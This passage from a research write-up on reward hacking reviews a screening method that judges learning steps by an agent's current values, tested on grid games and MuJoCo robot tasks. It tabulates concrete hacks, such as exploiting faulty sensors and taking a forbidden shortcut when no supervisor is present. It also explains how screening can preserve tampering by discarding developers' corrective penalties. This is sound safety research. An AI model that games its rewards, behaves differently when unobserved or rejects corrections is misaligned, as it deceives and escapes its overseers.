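when the algorithm runs the copies in the true environment often enough to remove sampling error. With the settings used in most of the grid games, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this comes to about 15.7 · ε_R + 0.21 · ε_Q. A reward-model error of 0.05 alone adds almost 0.8 to the limit. In practice the comparison is probably more accurate, since the same networks score both copies and many of their errors cancel. But the guarantee applies to one step at a time, so many accepted steps that each do a little harm could add up to a large loss.

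### Seven tests

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid games and on three robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten training runs each.

| Task | Intended behavior | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | Keep collecting a false reward of 5 while moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without taking a forbidden shortcut | Take the shortcut when no supervisor is present |
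| Tomato Watering | Water dry tomatoes | Use a bucket that makes everything look like watered tomatoes |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to a goal area | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in one small region for a bonus of 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hit the ground hard at speed to set off a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Run with the front end low to set off a faulty sensor |

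The ordinary algorithms learned the hacks. The screened agents finished with true performance comparable to the oracle's on all seven tasks, although they never saw the intended reward. Their average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. They reached good performance sooner than the oracle in three of the grid games. Agents that stopped learning after pretraining did much worse on the robot tasks, so the screened agents had not avoided the hacks simply by not learning anything new.

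The method needs starting data without hacks, because otherwise the reward model can't distinguish a hack from real progress. Random exploration quickly found the hacks in the grid games, so the researchers collected this data in versions with the hacks removed. In the robot tasks, random movement seldom met the conditions for a hack, so data from random actions was enough. Random movement alone would probably not have found the hack in Reacher, but the agent found it during ordinary training when the target happened to lie inside the bonus region. The task required the agent to hold its arm at the target, so it also received the bonus.

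In Box Moving, 300 updates on hack-free data protected the agent in every run, although most agents had not fully learned the task by then. Without any such data, the screened agent did no better than the ordinary one.

Much of the protection may come from the hack-free reward model itself. The researchers also tested an agent without the screen, freezing the reward model after pretraining and training the agent on its predictions. This matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. Its true performance also fell in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because the screened agent had used a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort. Screening therefore matters most where the starting data don't fully capture the intended reward.

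The method also becomes less reliable when the environment looks different from the one in the starting data. In Absent Supervisor, it missed more hacks when the number of supervisors on the screen changed from one to ten, although the change was purely visual.

The comparisons made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, increasing it from 75 to 135 minutes on Reacher, from 68 to 206 on Ant, and from 65 to 272 on HalfCheetah. Training takes longer the more often the agent receives an unexpected reward. Training two copies of a large language model for every surprising answer would take far more computation, and most of the language-model methods discussed so far don't keep a long-term store of experience for the screen to protect. An entropy term could also bypass the screen. If it acts on the full list of probabilities, it makes tampering more likely even when the algorithm discards every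 case.

### How screening locks in mistakes

The screen judges every change by the agent's present values, so it can preserve mistakes in them. In the hot stove example, the new repair method works 80% of the time, but the agent rates it at 0 after one failed attempt. Random exploration then leads the agent to try the method again, and the repair succeeds. A copy of the agent that learns from this success starts using the new method, so the present estimates score that copy at 0. The copy that doesn't learn from it scores 0.6, so the screen discards the experience that would have corrected the estimate.

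This did not happen often enough in the experiments to keep the agents' performance far below the oracle's, perhaps because most improvements were better ways of reaching results the agents already valued. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the extra reward of 5 didn't interfere with moving the box up, the screen accepted every step and the agent learned the best policy. But discarding every surprising step without making a forecast first kept agents from reaching the best performance.

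Mistaken aims are more serious. Suppose the agent has already learned to tamper and expects a reward of 1 for it. The developers then give tampering a reward of −1. A copy that learns from the penalty goes back to honest repairs, which the agent's current estimates score at 0.6. A copy that ignores the penalty keeps tampering, which the same estimates score at 1, so the algorithm discards the correction. Byrnes gave the same warning about avoidance.

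Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. They give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting boosts instead of finishing the race. If the reward model had learned from the start to give high reward for boosts, the screen would not reject a policy that circled to collect them. Developers therefore need to be confident in the agent's early values before they start screening, and they need a way to turn the screen off for their own corrections.

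### The remedies compared

The capability results in this table come from different models and tasks, so they do not rank the methods against one another.

| Method | What it limits | Capability cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing exploration over time | Visits late in training | None found; the best schedule gained 2.4 points | Most visits come early, when the agent has little foresight |
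| Reducing exploration as performance rises | Randomness in a successful agent | None found overall on robot tasks | Forces avoided acts while performance is low and counts hacks as success |
| Capping a novelty bonus or paying it only for correct answers | How much novelty can add to the reward | None found; gained about 2.4 points | A hack that passes the grader earns the reward and the bonus |
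| Applying entropy only to likely tokens | Pressure toward rare tokens | None found; the 99% version gained about 1 to 3 points on reasoning | Training still reinforces hacks that occur by chance |
| Raising the clipping limit instead of using an entropy term | Pressure toward acts the agent has never tried | No separate cost reported | A hack spreads faster once the agent finds it |
| Anchoring to a reference policy | Distance from early behavior | Hindered Mistral's training | Blocks rare discoveries along with rare hacks |
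| Keeping the hack out of reach early | Visits before the agent has foresight | Requires a separate safe environment | Agents without foresight may still learn the hack later |
| Asking for help | Acting alone in unfamiliar situations | 0.03 points of helpfulness on a 3-point scale when agents could quit; a mentor's time | The agent may be confident when it should ask |
| Modification-Considering Value Learning | Which experiences the agent learns from | Performance close to the oracle's, but 1.8 to 4.2 times the training time on robot tasks | Preserves mistaken values and can reject corrections |
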